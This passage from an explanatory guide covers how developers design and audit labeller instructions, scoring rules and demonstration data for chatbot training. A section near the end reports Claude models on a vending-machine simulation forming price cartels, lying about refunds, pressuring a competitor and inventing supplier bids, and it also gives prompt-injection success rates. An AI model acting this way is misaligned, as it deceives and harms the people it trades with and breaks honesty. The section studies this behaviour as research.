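The instructions should also cover what the asker already knows. Malaviya and colleagues give the example of a question about how antibiotics work, where a good answer depends on the person's expertise. Developers could tell labellers to assume the asker has no training in the subject unless the wording suggests otherwise. Someone who asks about "hepatotoxicity", for example, probably doesn't need to be told what the liver does.

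Labellers may not notice that a reply fails to name a country if they live in the one the model assumes. Wang and Suresh's audit found that models often assumed American rules when a question was in English. Malaviya and colleagues also found signs that default answers suit people in rich Western countries better, although their evaluators agreed only weakly to moderately about this. Developers could tell labellers to prefer a reply that names the country whose law or products it describes. Even the dose in "take two tablets" depends on the country, since a British paracetamol tablet usually contains 500 mg and a regular-strength American one 325 mg.

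Labellers also need a rule for when the chatbot should ask a question back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being asked about weight causes each person one unit of annoyance, and that the standard dose does 50 units of harm to anyone for whom it is too high. Asking is then worthwhile if the dose would be too high for more than one asker in 50. Labellers would disagree about the real numbers, so developers should estimate them and turn the result into a rule. For example, they could tell labellers to prefer a question if a wrong guess could injure someone, and a direct answer if the person could easily correct the guess. They should also say how to judge a reply that both gives the dose and asks about weight, since it may be better than doing only one.

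Accuracy and tone can conflict, as when a warm reply gets the maximum dose wrong and a curt one gets it right. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest collecting separate ratings or telling labellers which quality has priority. One possible rule is that an error outweighs any difference in tone if it could change what the person does. But a labeller who doesn't notice the error will still choose the warm reply, so it is safer to collect separate ratings and have people who can check the facts rate accuracy.

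### How much context changes a preference

Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which the better of two replies depends on the context. GPT-4 Turbo generated prompts, each with two replies and two contexts that favour different replies. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student on a nutrition course should get the reply about vitamins and history, while a student preparing for a business competition should get the one about sales.

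Without the context, a reward model chose the intended reply from each pair 51% of the time, about chance. Its accuracy rose to 86.7% when it was given a sentence on what the reply should include, and to 74.9% when it was given a description of the asker's situation. Further training, partly on similar examples, raised these figures to 98.5% and 96.2%. In a check of 100 samples, people agreed with at least 95% of the intended choices. The pairs were deliberately easy to judge once the context was known, so context should help less with real questions.

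The benefit also depends on knowing the context rather than guessing it. GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two replies for a sample of real choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Adding the guessed context raised the original reward model's accuracy only from 77.6% to 79.3%.

In another experiment, GPT-4 Turbo relabelled the test set from the point of view of five invented users. Without information about the user, the specially trained reward model's defaults matched 78% of one user's choices but 31% of another's. With a profile of each user, which GPT-4 inferred from 32 of their choices, average accuracy rose from 52.8% to 76.2%.

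Pitis and colleagues also derive a limit on the reward model's error that separates poor judgement from a wrong assumption about the context. Let Δ be the difference in value between two replies, c the true context and ĉ the context that the model assumes. A hat on Δ marks the model's estimate. Then

|Δ(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

Suppose the asker weighs 34 kg, and the reply that asks about weight is worth three points more than the reply that gives a dose. If the reward model were given the weight, it would estimate this difference at 2.5 points. Without the weight, it scores the replies as if the asker were a healthy adult and puts the dose one point ahead, a difference of −1. The total error is 4 points, of which 0.5 comes from the model's judgement and 3.5 from its assumption about the asker.

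Developers therefore need to show labellers the context and also record it in the training file. If only the labellers know that the asker weighs 34 kg, training the reward model runs into the hidden context problem that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe. Even recorded context may have too little effect. When Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to rate bad answers higher, the original reward model still agreed with people's preferences on 64.8% of Chatbot Arena pairs. A model that followed the instruction would have agreed on well below 50%.

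### The scoring rule as an instruction

A scoring rule also affects how a model or a labeller answers, sometimes more than the written instructions do. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing gives a higher average score than "I don't know" whenever there is any chance of being right, even 1%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why models still state falsehoods confidently after training that is often meant to prevent this. Most of the benchmarks that developers compete on use this kind of scoring. In one example, the researchers asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

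Kalai and colleagues also show that a model would make errors after its first training on text, even if the text contained none. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their argument about scoring explains why later training fails to replace these errors with "I don't know".

Subtracting points for wrong answers changes the incentive. With a penalty of k points, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, developers can therefore set the penalty at

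k = t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points.

| Chance of being right | Average score with no penalty | Average score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

A 90% threshold needs a penalty of 9. Developers could set a higher threshold for questions about doses than for film trivia. They should state the threshold, because someone who doesn't know the penalty can't tell when to stop guessing.

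The rule works as intended only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains models to do this by asking for a confidence level with each answer. The reward is one point for a correct answer, minus a Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A model that is right 60% of the time has an average penalty of 0.33 if it states 90% confidence and 0.24 if it states 60%. The average penalty is lowest when the stated confidence matches the model's actual chance of being right. The paper reports that this method improves both accuracy and confidence estimates, whereas rewarding only correct answers often makes confidence estimates worse.

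Preference pairs have no zero score to give "I don't know", so the instructions have to specify where it ranks. A sensible order is a right answer, then "I don't know", then a wrong answer. Even with this instruction, a labeller who can't tell that an answer is wrong will probably rank it above "I don't know".

If developers check labellers against known answers and count every skipped item as a failure, labellers will guess when they are unsure. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering "unsure" or "cannot judge" options and not penalising people who use them. If many labellers choose one of these options for the same item, the question or the instructions may be unclear.

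### Running a pilot

A small trial can reveal problems before developers pay for the full dataset. The simplest test is to ask a labeller the same question more than once. In PRISM, one labeller rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. People have little reason to hold a firm view about a greeting, so such ratings contain almost no information about their values.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per labeller, with at least 20 other items between each item and its repeat so that labellers don't just remember their answers. A labeller who picks at random between two replies will match their earlier choice about half the time. Their chance of matching on 15 or more of 20 repeated items is 2%, compared with 99% for a labeller who normally repeats 90% of their choices.

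Repeating items adds little to the cost of a large job. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, five people label 2,000 items each at $0.50 a label, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeats take up a larger share of smaller jobs, because 20 repeats are more than 5% of the items when a labeller judges fewer than 400.

Developers should also show each pair of replies in both orders. Suppose reply A wins 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. If half the labellers see each order, A's overall share is 60%, and order shifts the result by ten points in either direction. If every labeller sees A first, the data will show 70%, and developers won't be able to tell that position affected the result.

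Rewording a question tests whether labellers respond to its meaning. In the PluriHarms dataset, people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings for three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent. One pair asked for ways to tamper with a nuclear reactor's controls, and one labeller rated the two versions 100 and 0. Across the three pairs, labellers' ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. However, only one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some labellers may have seen a real difference between the reactor prompts, since ignoring alarms is not the same as suppressing an automatic shutdown.

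The averages help separate a systematic effect of wording from random changes. For the reactor pair, the average rating fell from 79.6 to 64.7, so one wording made the request seem more dangerous overall. For a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of labellers changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the average moved only from 48.2 to 49.3 because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. A larger panel would reduce the problem with the software question but not with the reactor question.

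Written reasons can reveal what labellers looked at. Malaviya and colleagues found that evaluators who were given details about the asker cited style as a reason less often, by about 5 to 7 percentage points. But people can't report an assumption they don't know they made. The paracetamol labeller would probably write "clear and direct". Asking "Who did you imagine was asking?" is more likely to reveal that the labeller assumed a healthy adult, though people may invent an answer afterwards.

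All these tests can miss an assumption that every labeller shares. If all 20 labellers picture a healthy adult, they will repeat their choices, ignore the order of the replies and agree with one another. The pilot therefore needs to repeat some pairs with different details about the asker. Suppose labellers choose the reply that gives a dose when they have no details and when the asker is a healthy 75 kg adult, but choose the reply that asks a question when the asker weighs 34 kg. They probably assumed a healthy adult when they had no details. If they choose the dose every time, they may prefer short answers or not know that weight matters.

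Comparing groups can reveal assumptions that a uniform panel would miss. Coyne distinguishes a representative panel, which matches the population, from a diverse one, which includes many relevant kinds of experience. Developers need a representative panel to measure public opinion, but they need a diverse one to find possible harms, because affected people may notice dangers that others overlook. For paracetamol, that means including people who care for frail relatives, even if they are a small share of users.

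Suppose 70% of carers choose the question about weight, compared with 30% of other labellers. Developers could give both groups the same details about the asker. If the gap closes, the groups had probably pictured different people. If it remains, developers could define "helpful" more precisely and try again. If the gap remains after both changes, it is more likely to reflect a difference in values. As further checks, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 labellers and using differential item functioning, a statistical method for finding questions that people from different groups answer differently even though their other answers are similar.

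### Noise or a minority view

Developers often respond to a poor pilot by removing the least consistent labellers. Ghafouri and colleagues used the PluriHarms ratings to test how much this could matter. Language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy. The researchers measured how much each labeller's ratings varied within a theme, then divided this by the variation in random groups of prompts rated by the same person. They called labellers with high ratios inconsistent.

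They then simulated panels of five people and counted a prompt as harmful if the majority rated it above 50. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half of labellers, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The headline figure of 18.6% for removing inconsistent labellers may combine both comparisons, since 28 changes out of about 150 prompts would give that figure. If so, removing only the less consistent half changed the verdict for about 11% of prompts.

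The reported 13-point shift in average ratings also looks overstated. In the detailed results, the more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful than the other half did, by an average of 13.19 points out of 100. If the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. That is still a substantial change in one direction, so the filter did more than remove random noise.

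The filter may have removed people with a more permissive view. This is more likely because the study measures inconsistency by comparing ratings of different prompts on the same theme. A labeller who rates a question about the warning signs of self-harm at 5 and a request for methods at 95 will look inconsistent, while one who rates everything on the subject at 90 will look reliable. The measure could therefore favour people who judge by topic over those who pay attention to the details of each request.

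Repeating identical questions separates noise from a stable minority view. If the permissive labellers give the same ratings a week later, and again after a rewording that keeps the meaning, they have a settled view and developers shouldn't discard it as noise. If their ratings vary, developers have a better case for giving them less weight. Developers can't tell from repeats whether a stable labeller has different values or understands "harmful" differently, so the group comparison and interviews are still necessary.

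Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, sex, politics and other traits explained little of the inconsistency, so their filter probably didn't remove one demographic group. But their analysis included only 97 people, and the filter could still have removed a minority view that isn't tied to a demographic group. They also say they don't yet know whether filtering produces better reward models.

How developers should handle a stable minority view depends on the role they chose for the labellers. If the labellers are an extension of the developers' own judgement, the developers may overrule the minority, but they should record that they did. If the developers want to measure public opinion, they should keep the minority's share of the votes. If the labellers have authority, dropping the minority would defeat the purpose of the panel. Coyne describes jury learning, which models each labeller separately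 and lets developers choose how much each group counts. Developers then at least choose the weights openly, whereas the standard formula combines the labels by Borda count.

### A one-page protocol

The number of repeats and their spacing follow Ghafouri and colleagues. The other quantities are reasonable but untested starting points. With 20 labellers each judging 140 items at $0.50 per item, the pilot would cost $1,400, plus the time needed for written reasons and interviews.

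1. List the qualities that labellers will judge, such as accuracy and tone. For each one, write down whether labellers extend the developers' judgement, give evidence or have authority, and choose the labellers accordingly.
2. Take 50 real prompts with two replies each. For each pair, name a fact about the asker that would reverse the choice. Put the common ones in the instructions, and save any details that labellers see in the training file.
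3. Define words such as "helpful". State what labellers should assume about the asker's knowledge and country, when a question is better than an answer, and whether accuracy outweighs tone.
4. Give different labellers different worked examples. Include some in which the same two replies get opposite verdicts because the asker has changed.
5. State how "I don't know" ranks against right and wrong answers. If a numerical score is involved, choose a confidence threshold t and set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t). Let labellers say that they can't judge, without losing pay.
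6. Give each labeller 100 ordinary items, 20 exact repeats, ten reworded items and ten items with changed details about the asker. Separate the repeats by at least 20 other items and randomise the order of replies. Ask for a reason on ten items, and ask whom the labeller pictured.
7. Look at the items with changed details first, because labellers who all share an assumption will pass the other tests. Then check the repeats, the rewordings and the effect of order, and compare the relevant groups.
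8. Before removing a labeller for unusual answers, check whether they gave the same answers to the repeated items. Calculate the majority labels with and without the people you plan to remove, and read the prompts whose labels change.
9. Revise the instructions and run the pilot again with new labellers. Store the version of the instructions with every label, so that anyone who later finds an odd habit in the model can see what its teachers had read.

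## Checking demonstrations for what their authors took for granted

A labeller who compares two replies adds one choice to the training file. Somebody who writes a demonstration adds every word of an answer. For an answer made up of the words w₁, w₂ and so on, the training error is

error = −Σ ln P(wₜ | prompt, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

The model lowers this error by using anything in the prompt or the answer so far that helps it predict the next word. The formula doesn't mark which words contain what the demonstration is meant to teach.

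### Writing habits

The clearest early evidence comes from natural language inference, a widely studied reading task. A program gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely false (contradiction). To build two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed paid workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

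The right label should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. But in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI's test examples. Always giving the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

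The workers had found quick ways to write. To contradict a premise, many negated it, so "nobody" and "no" became signs of contradiction. For a sentence that might be true, they often added a purpose, such as "to help provide for her family". For one that had to be true, they made the premise more general, for example by replacing "dog" with "animal". The instructions probably encouraged some of this, because their worked example described two dogs running through a field as "animals outdoors", and both words became signs of entailment. Parmar and colleagues later measured the same kind of copying from instructions in other datasets.

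Programs trained on the data picked up the habits. Gururangan and colleagues called a test example easy if their classifier labelled it correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard otherwise. The best of three leading programs scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Some hard examples may be difficult for other reasons, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the program relied on those habits.

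Those programs are old, but researchers still use the method. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trained another hypothesis-only model, and its top signs of contradiction were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". The researchers then gave less weight to examples with strong clues of this kind when training the main model. Without this correction, the main model's accuracy on SNLI was only 0.20 percentage points lower. However, the ordinary test set is a poor test of whether the correction helps, because the people who wrote it had the same habits.

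### The partial-input test

Developers can run the same test on a chatbot's demonstrations. These have no fixed labels, so the developers first have to choose a feature of the answer to predict. Suppose that in 400 of 1,000 demonstrations about medicines, the question mentions the asker's weight or an illness. The developers want to know whether the authors noticed these details.

1. Choose a feature of the answer that ought to depend on part of the question. Here it could be whether the answer gives a dose with no warning and no question.
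2. Make a copy of the questions with that part removed.
3. Train one small classifier to predict the feature from the shortened questions and another to predict it from the full ones. Test both on demonstrations that neither has seen.
4. Compare both scores with the score for always guessing the commoner outcome.
5. Read the examples on which the first classifier was most confident, and look for the words it relied on.

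If 80% of the 400 answers give the dose straight away, a classifier that always predicts this will score 80%. If one classifier scores 88% without the personal details and another scores 95% with them, that suggests the authors used the details. If both score 88%, either the authors ignored the details or the classifiers were too crude to detect their effect. Reading 20 answers to people with a low weight or liver disease would probably show which.

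A high score from partial input doesn't always indicate a problem. If a drug is dangerous for most people, its name alone should help predict a warning. A low score doesn't show that the dataset is free of hidden assumptions either, since a simple classifier misses subtle patterns. The test also can't find an assumption if the questions never vary in the relevant detail. For example, if nobody in the dataset mentions their weight, developers can't test the effect of removing it and have to commission questions that include it.

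Balancing the data is better than deleting the offending examples. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if developers removed every contradiction that contains "no", the word would become a sign of the other two labels. Deletion would also remove good examples, such as those that correctly infer that a dog is an animal. For the medicine questions, developers could add direct answers to people whose details make the standard dose safe, and careful answers to people whose details don't. Writing new examples takes time and money, which is why *HypoNLI* (2020) tried to reduce the effect of these habits during training instead.

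### Recognising the author

Authors also have individual habits. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva et al., 2019) found that models could learn to recognise who had written an example, and that they often did worse on examples by people whose work wasn't in the training data. A test set written by the same people as the training set can therefore make a model look better than it is.

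This matters most if each author covers one topic. If a terse pharmacist writes every medical demonstration and a patient retired teacher writes every history one, nothing in the data distinguishes the pharmacist's manner from the right way to discuss medicine. A model trained on it will probably be terse even when someone asking about medicine is frightened, and will patiently explain history to someone who only wants a date.

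Developers can check whether demonstrations carry their authors' habits by training a classifier to guess who wrote each answer. If ten authors wrote equal shares, random guessing would score 10%, so a score of 60% would mean the authors are easy to recognise. A recognisable style does no harm in itself, so developers should also train the model on nine authors and test it on the tenth, leaving out each author in turn. If scores fall sharply on the left-out author, the model has learned something about the people as well as the task. Developers can make both checks possible by giving every topic to at least two authors and storing an author code with each demonstration.

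### Facts the author knew and the model doesn't

People who know a fact, or have just looked it up, usually state it plainly. A model that doesn't know the fact can still learn to state it plainly.

Suppose an author answers a question about a small museum with "It opened in 1974". Before training, the model begins half its answers to such questions with a hedge and half without, and it gives the year 1974 a probability of 2%. The plain opening contributes −ln 0.5, or 0.69, to the training error, and the year contributes −ln 0.02, or 3.9. Every demonstration opens without a hedge, so the model can cut the 0.69 to 0.01 across the whole dataset by learning to open that way. The year appears in one demonstration, and learning it helps with no other question, so the model will probably learn to leave out the hedge long before it learns the date.

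Suppose the trained model is then asked 100 new questions. It knows the answers to 60 and would guess the other 40 correctly 5% of the time. If it always answers plainly, it gets 62 right and 38 wrong, and the person asking can't tell which are which. The author could instead have written "I don't know" wherever the model lacked the fact. If the model then learned to tell known from unknown questions 90% of the time, it would give about 54 right answers and four wrong ones, and decline the other 42. That is 34 fewer wrong answers and eight fewer right ones. A scoring rule that rewards guessing would train the model to answer everything again.

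Gekhman and colleagues studied this gap in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They fine-tuned models on factual questions, with no documents to consult, and varied the share of examples containing facts the model didn't already know. The models learned these examples much more slowly than examples that matched what they knew, and as they eventually learned them, their tendency to give false answers rose linearly. The experiment tested how well the models could still use their existing knowledge, so the errors weren't limited to the new facts. The museum example explains why a model guesses when it doesn't know something, but not why it would start getting familiar facts wrong.

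*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues, who found that a model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers paired with unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. This supports the museum account and means developers can change the habit by changing those answers. Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that once a model has learned a new fact, the words of the answer also become more likely in unrelated contexts, so the museum's 1974 might appear as the date of something else. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* also criticizes earlier studies for mixing several types of knowledge in training and relying mainly on questions answered without documents. The straight line may therefore hide differences between types of fact, and it may not apply to other tasks.

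Before training, developers can test whether the model already knows the facts in the demonstrations by asking it each demonstration's question ten times. One right answer doesn't show that it knows the fact, because a model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly has a 40% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. A cut-off of seven right answers would be much safer. *Gradual Learning* (2024) reviews evidence that fine-tuning on facts the model is likely to get right leads to higher test accuracy and preserves more of its earlier knowledge than fine-tuning on everything.

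For facts below the cut-off, developers can put a source in the prompt, write an answer that admits uncertainty or leave the demonstration out. They have to sort the questions again for each new model. If the next model can correctly say when the museum opened, the old "I don't know" would train it to withhold the date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 states a similar aim of training Claude to answer when it is confident and decline when it isn't.

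### Cues the learner shouldn't use

Imitation can also go wrong when the learner has plenty of information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A program learns to drive from recordings that show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. It learns to brake when the light is on.

Suppose a driver brakes 20 times in ten minutes of driving, recorded at ten frames a second, and a light in each frame shows whether the brake was on in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" fails only when the driver presses or releases the pedal. That is 40 frames out of 6,000, so the rule looks successful, with 99.3% accuracy on the recording. On the road, a program that follows it will never start braking, because the light comes on only after the program has braked.

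*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) explains the error through a hidden common cause. A hazard makes the driver brake, which turns on the light, so the light is correlated with braking a moment later. This correlation no longer holds when the learner is driving.

The usual check, testing how well the model predicts demonstrations it hasn't seen, can be misleading. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two versions of a driving program in a realistic video game, one of which also received the car's recent positions.

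| Measure | Without recent positions | With recent positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen demonstrations | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Distance driven | 268.95 | 144.92 |
| Interventions | 1.30 | 2.94 |
| Collisions | 3.38 | 6.49 |

The version with more information predicted the human driver better but drove worse. The collision figures varied widely between runs, and Wang and colleagues didn't test why the extra information hurt. De Haan and colleagues ran a more direct experiment, adding the demonstrator's previous action to the information available to learners in several simple games and control tasks. The learners then needed many more demonstrations to do as well as they had without it, or never did. In the game Pong, adding the previous action improved predictions on demonstrations the learner hadn't seen but lowered its score in play.

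De Haan and colleagues propose intervening on the suspected cue. If an experimenter switches the dashboard light on and off while the road stays the same, the human driver's braking won't change, which shows that the light isn't a cause. Many possible cues give too many combinations to train a network for each (ten cues give 2¹⁰, or 1,024), so they train one network with a random selection of cues blanked out each time, and it can then act as any of the 1,024 versions. They ask the expert about the situations in which the versions disagree most. If no expert is available, they let different versions act and favour the ones that get the highest reward. They report needing far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert is repeatedly asked what to do in situations the learner's own actions have led to. But the approach needs cues that developers can separate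 from one another, and either an expert to question or somewhere safe to fail.

*GABRIL* (2025) records where the demonstrator looks and uses the gaze data during training to steer the model towards the same parts of the image. This should help with a light the driver ignores, though presumably less with one the driver often glances at.

### Information the learner can't see

The hospital pharmacist who writes answers with a patient's chart open creates a similar problem in text. Suppose she often writes "Since your kidneys are healthy, take two tablets". She uses that opening only when the chart shows healthy kidneys, so in the training file it is a reliable sign that the full dose is safe. The trained model has no chart, but it may still produce the opening because so many demonstrations begin that way, and it will then probably give the full dose. The opening works like the brake light,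 since it was a reliable sign only while somebody who had seen the chart was writing it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) discusses "causal delusion", a term Ortega and colleagues used in 2021 for errors that arise from hidden causes of this kind.

Developers can also test the model by asking it the same question with a chart that shows healthy kidneys, with one that shows kidney disease, and with no chart. The advice should differ between the first two, and without a chart the model shouldn't claim to know anything about the kidneys. Another test is to supply the chart that shows disease, begin the model's answer with "Since your kidneys are healthy", and see whether the model corrects itself. Anthropic tests Claude for related errors, such as behaving as though it has a tool when none is connected.

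Removing the dashboard from the picture helps with the driving data because the driver never needed the light, but the pharmacist did need the chart. Developers should therefore add the chart to the prompt or have her rewrite the answer using only what the model will see.

### The business training behind Claude Opus 4.7

A recent case is harder to classify. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. According to the paper, the dataset looked like ordinary training data but was later found to increase dishonesty. The paper cites Anthropic's system card for the next model, Opus 4.8, which gives a shorter and slightly different account.

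Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 was trained in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents, and that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". It doesn't describe the training material, call it a dataset, or explain how it linked the training to this behavior. It cites the case as an example of how it monitors "training environments", a term that usually means practice tasks with a reward rather than written demonstrations. The case is therefore good evidence that training with a harmless-sounding purpose can make a model less honest, but it doesn't establish that demonstrations were responsible.

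The behaviour is better documented. Andon Labs, an AI testing company, runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending-machine business for a year. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the company reports that Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Anthropic removed the training for Opus 4.8. The new model still fixed prices, though less often, and Andon Labs found none of the other behaviour.

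Opus 4.8 was also much worse at business than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and accepted prices about twice as high. Starting from $500, it finished the year with $2,992 at its highest effort setting, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. At the next setting down, the gap was much smaller, $5,787 against $7,971. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning at the highest setting filled the model's memory and made it forget things, so the missing training may explain only part of the gap.

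In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the removal probably also made the model more vulnerable to instructions planted in material it reads. Anthropic's figures are mixed. Without extra safeguards, single attacks on Opus 4.8 in coding tasks succeeded 7.03% of the time, up from 2.34% for Opus 4.7. In web browsing the rate fell from 40.0% to 31.5%, but testers had designed those attacks against Opus 4.7.

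Two successive models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of one block of training. Anthropic may have run a controlled comparison, but it hasn't published one. The removal also didn't end the problem in later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Claude Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier behaviour, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 made a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers.

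One possible explanation is that the training's designers assumed the model would always face an opponent. If the other party in every exercise is trying to cheat, suspicion and bluffing will often work, and the model won't learn to stop when it deals with an honest customer. Anthropic hasn't said whether this happened. Reading the material in advance might not have revealed the problem, since the machine-learning researchers in Ye and colleagues' study did only a little better than chance at predicting side effects from a dataset. Developers who train a model to negotiate should therefore also test how it treats people who have done nothing wrong.

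### A checklist for each demonstration set

Developers should fill in this table while the authors can still answer questions. The tests in the first two rows need a few hundred demonstrations, but the others can start with a few dozen.

| What to record | What the author may have assumed | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions and examples the author read | A direct answer is always best | Partial-input test | Details in the question don't help to predict the answer |
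| Who wrote each answer, and on which topics | Everybody writes about medicine this way | Guess the author, then test on authors left out of training | Scores fall on unfamiliar authors |
| What the author knew or looked up | The model knows it too | Ask the model ten times before fine-tuning | It is rarely right, but the demonstration states the fact plainly |
| What the author could see | The model will see the same chart | Supply the chart, change it, then remove it | The advice stays the same, or the model refers to a missing chart |
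| What the recording shows besides the task | The learner will ignore the dashboard light | Change the cue and keep everything else the same | The action follows the cue |
| Whom the author pictured as the reader | A healthy adult in the author's own country | Ask the author to answer again for a 34 kg reader, or one abroad | The new answer differs, but the original question doesn't say who is asking |
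| Whom the author pictured on the other side of a deal | An opponent who cheats | Put the trained model with honest customers and suppliers | It deceives them |

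## Finding out what a preference dataset rewards

Developers who suspect that their labellers prefer answers with lists can check in an afternoon. For each preference pair, they note whether the chosen answer contains a list and whether the rejected one does. This gives four counts, shown here with invented numbers for 1,000 pairs.

| | Rejected answer has a list | Rejected answer has no list |
|---|---|---|
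| Chosen answer has a list | 300 | 130 |
| Chosen answer has no list | 70 | 500 |

In 800 of these pairs, both answers have a list or neither does, so we can't use those labels to tell whether labellers prefer lists. In the other 200, labellers chose the answer with the list 130 times, or 65%. If they didn't care about lists, that count would usually fall between 86 and 114.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, counted features this way in 2,500 examples from a collection used to train many of the best open reward models. Labellers chose the answer structured as a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer wasn't, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. The jargon result could easily be due to chance if it came from 200 pairs, but would be strong evidence of a preference if it came from 2,000, so developers should report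 the number of differing pairs along with the percentage.

The count can also mislead developers about which feature labellers preferred. Suppose the list was the longer answer in 150 of the 200 pairs and won 115 of them, but was the shorter answer in the other 50 and won only 15. The longer answer won at least 70% of the time in both groups, so labellers may not have cared about lists at all. Counting only pairs of similar length would separate a preference for lists from a preference for length, but each additional feature that developers hold constant leaves fewer pairs to count.

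A script can detect a list but not confidence or politeness. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, give that job to a language model, which works through a prepared list of traits and picks the answer that shows more of each. If the answers differ on a trait in a share r of the pairs, and the answer with more of it wins a share w of those, the trait's strength is

strength = r × (2w − 1)

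The lists in the invented example have a strength of 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. In data from Chatbot Arena, structured formatting had a strength of 0.17 and verbosity 0.16, both higher than factual correctness at 0.11. In MultiPref, where experts and non-experts labelled the same pairs, verbosity had a strength of 0.37 in both sets of non-expert labels, compared with 0.30 and 0.32 in the two expert sets. Hiring experts weakened the preference for long answers, but most of it remained.

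### Letting the data suggest the features

An audit that uses a prepared list of features can only test the ones somebody thought to include. Movva and colleagues instead used a method that takes its features from the answers themselves, and found that answers stressing sustainability do very badly in the Community Alignment dataset. Few people auditing for tone and formatting would think to count mentions of renewable energy.

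The method first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers (here 1,536) that represents the text's meaning. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's cancels much of what they share. If both paracetamol replies discuss tablets and headaches, the difference should mostly reflect that one gives a dose and the other asks about weight.

The 1,536 differences mean nothing to a reader, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder on them. This is a small neural network that learns its own short vocabulary of features, describes each item using only a few of them, and tries to rebuild the item from that description. "Sparse" refers to the few features it may use at once. Here the vocabulary has 32 features, and a typical pair uses about four:

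embedding of A − embedding of B ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

Each d is a fixed pattern of 1,536 numbers that the network learns from the whole dataset. Each z is a single number for a given pair of answers. It is positive if answer A has more of the feature, negative if B does, and zero if the feature doesn't help describe the difference.

The features come without names, so the researchers show a language model five pairs with high values for a feature and ask what distinguishes the answers. They repeat this with different examples to get five candidate names, then test each name on 300 pairs that weren't used to generate it. For each pair, a second model picks the answer that better fits the name, and the researchers calculate the correlation between its choices and the feature's values. They keep the name with the highest correlation, but drop the feature if that correlation could be due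 to chance.

About 20 of the 32 features passed in an average dataset. The mean correlation was only 0.33, so a name is a rough guide to its feature, and Movva and colleagues recommend reading pairs with a range of feature values before relying on a name. Their test is fairly demanding because it includes pairs in which the feature is weak. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which applies similar methods to the choices of model graders, tests its names only on pairs in which the feature is strong.

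So far, nobody has looked at the labels. The last step takes one feature at a time and estimates how well it predicts them:

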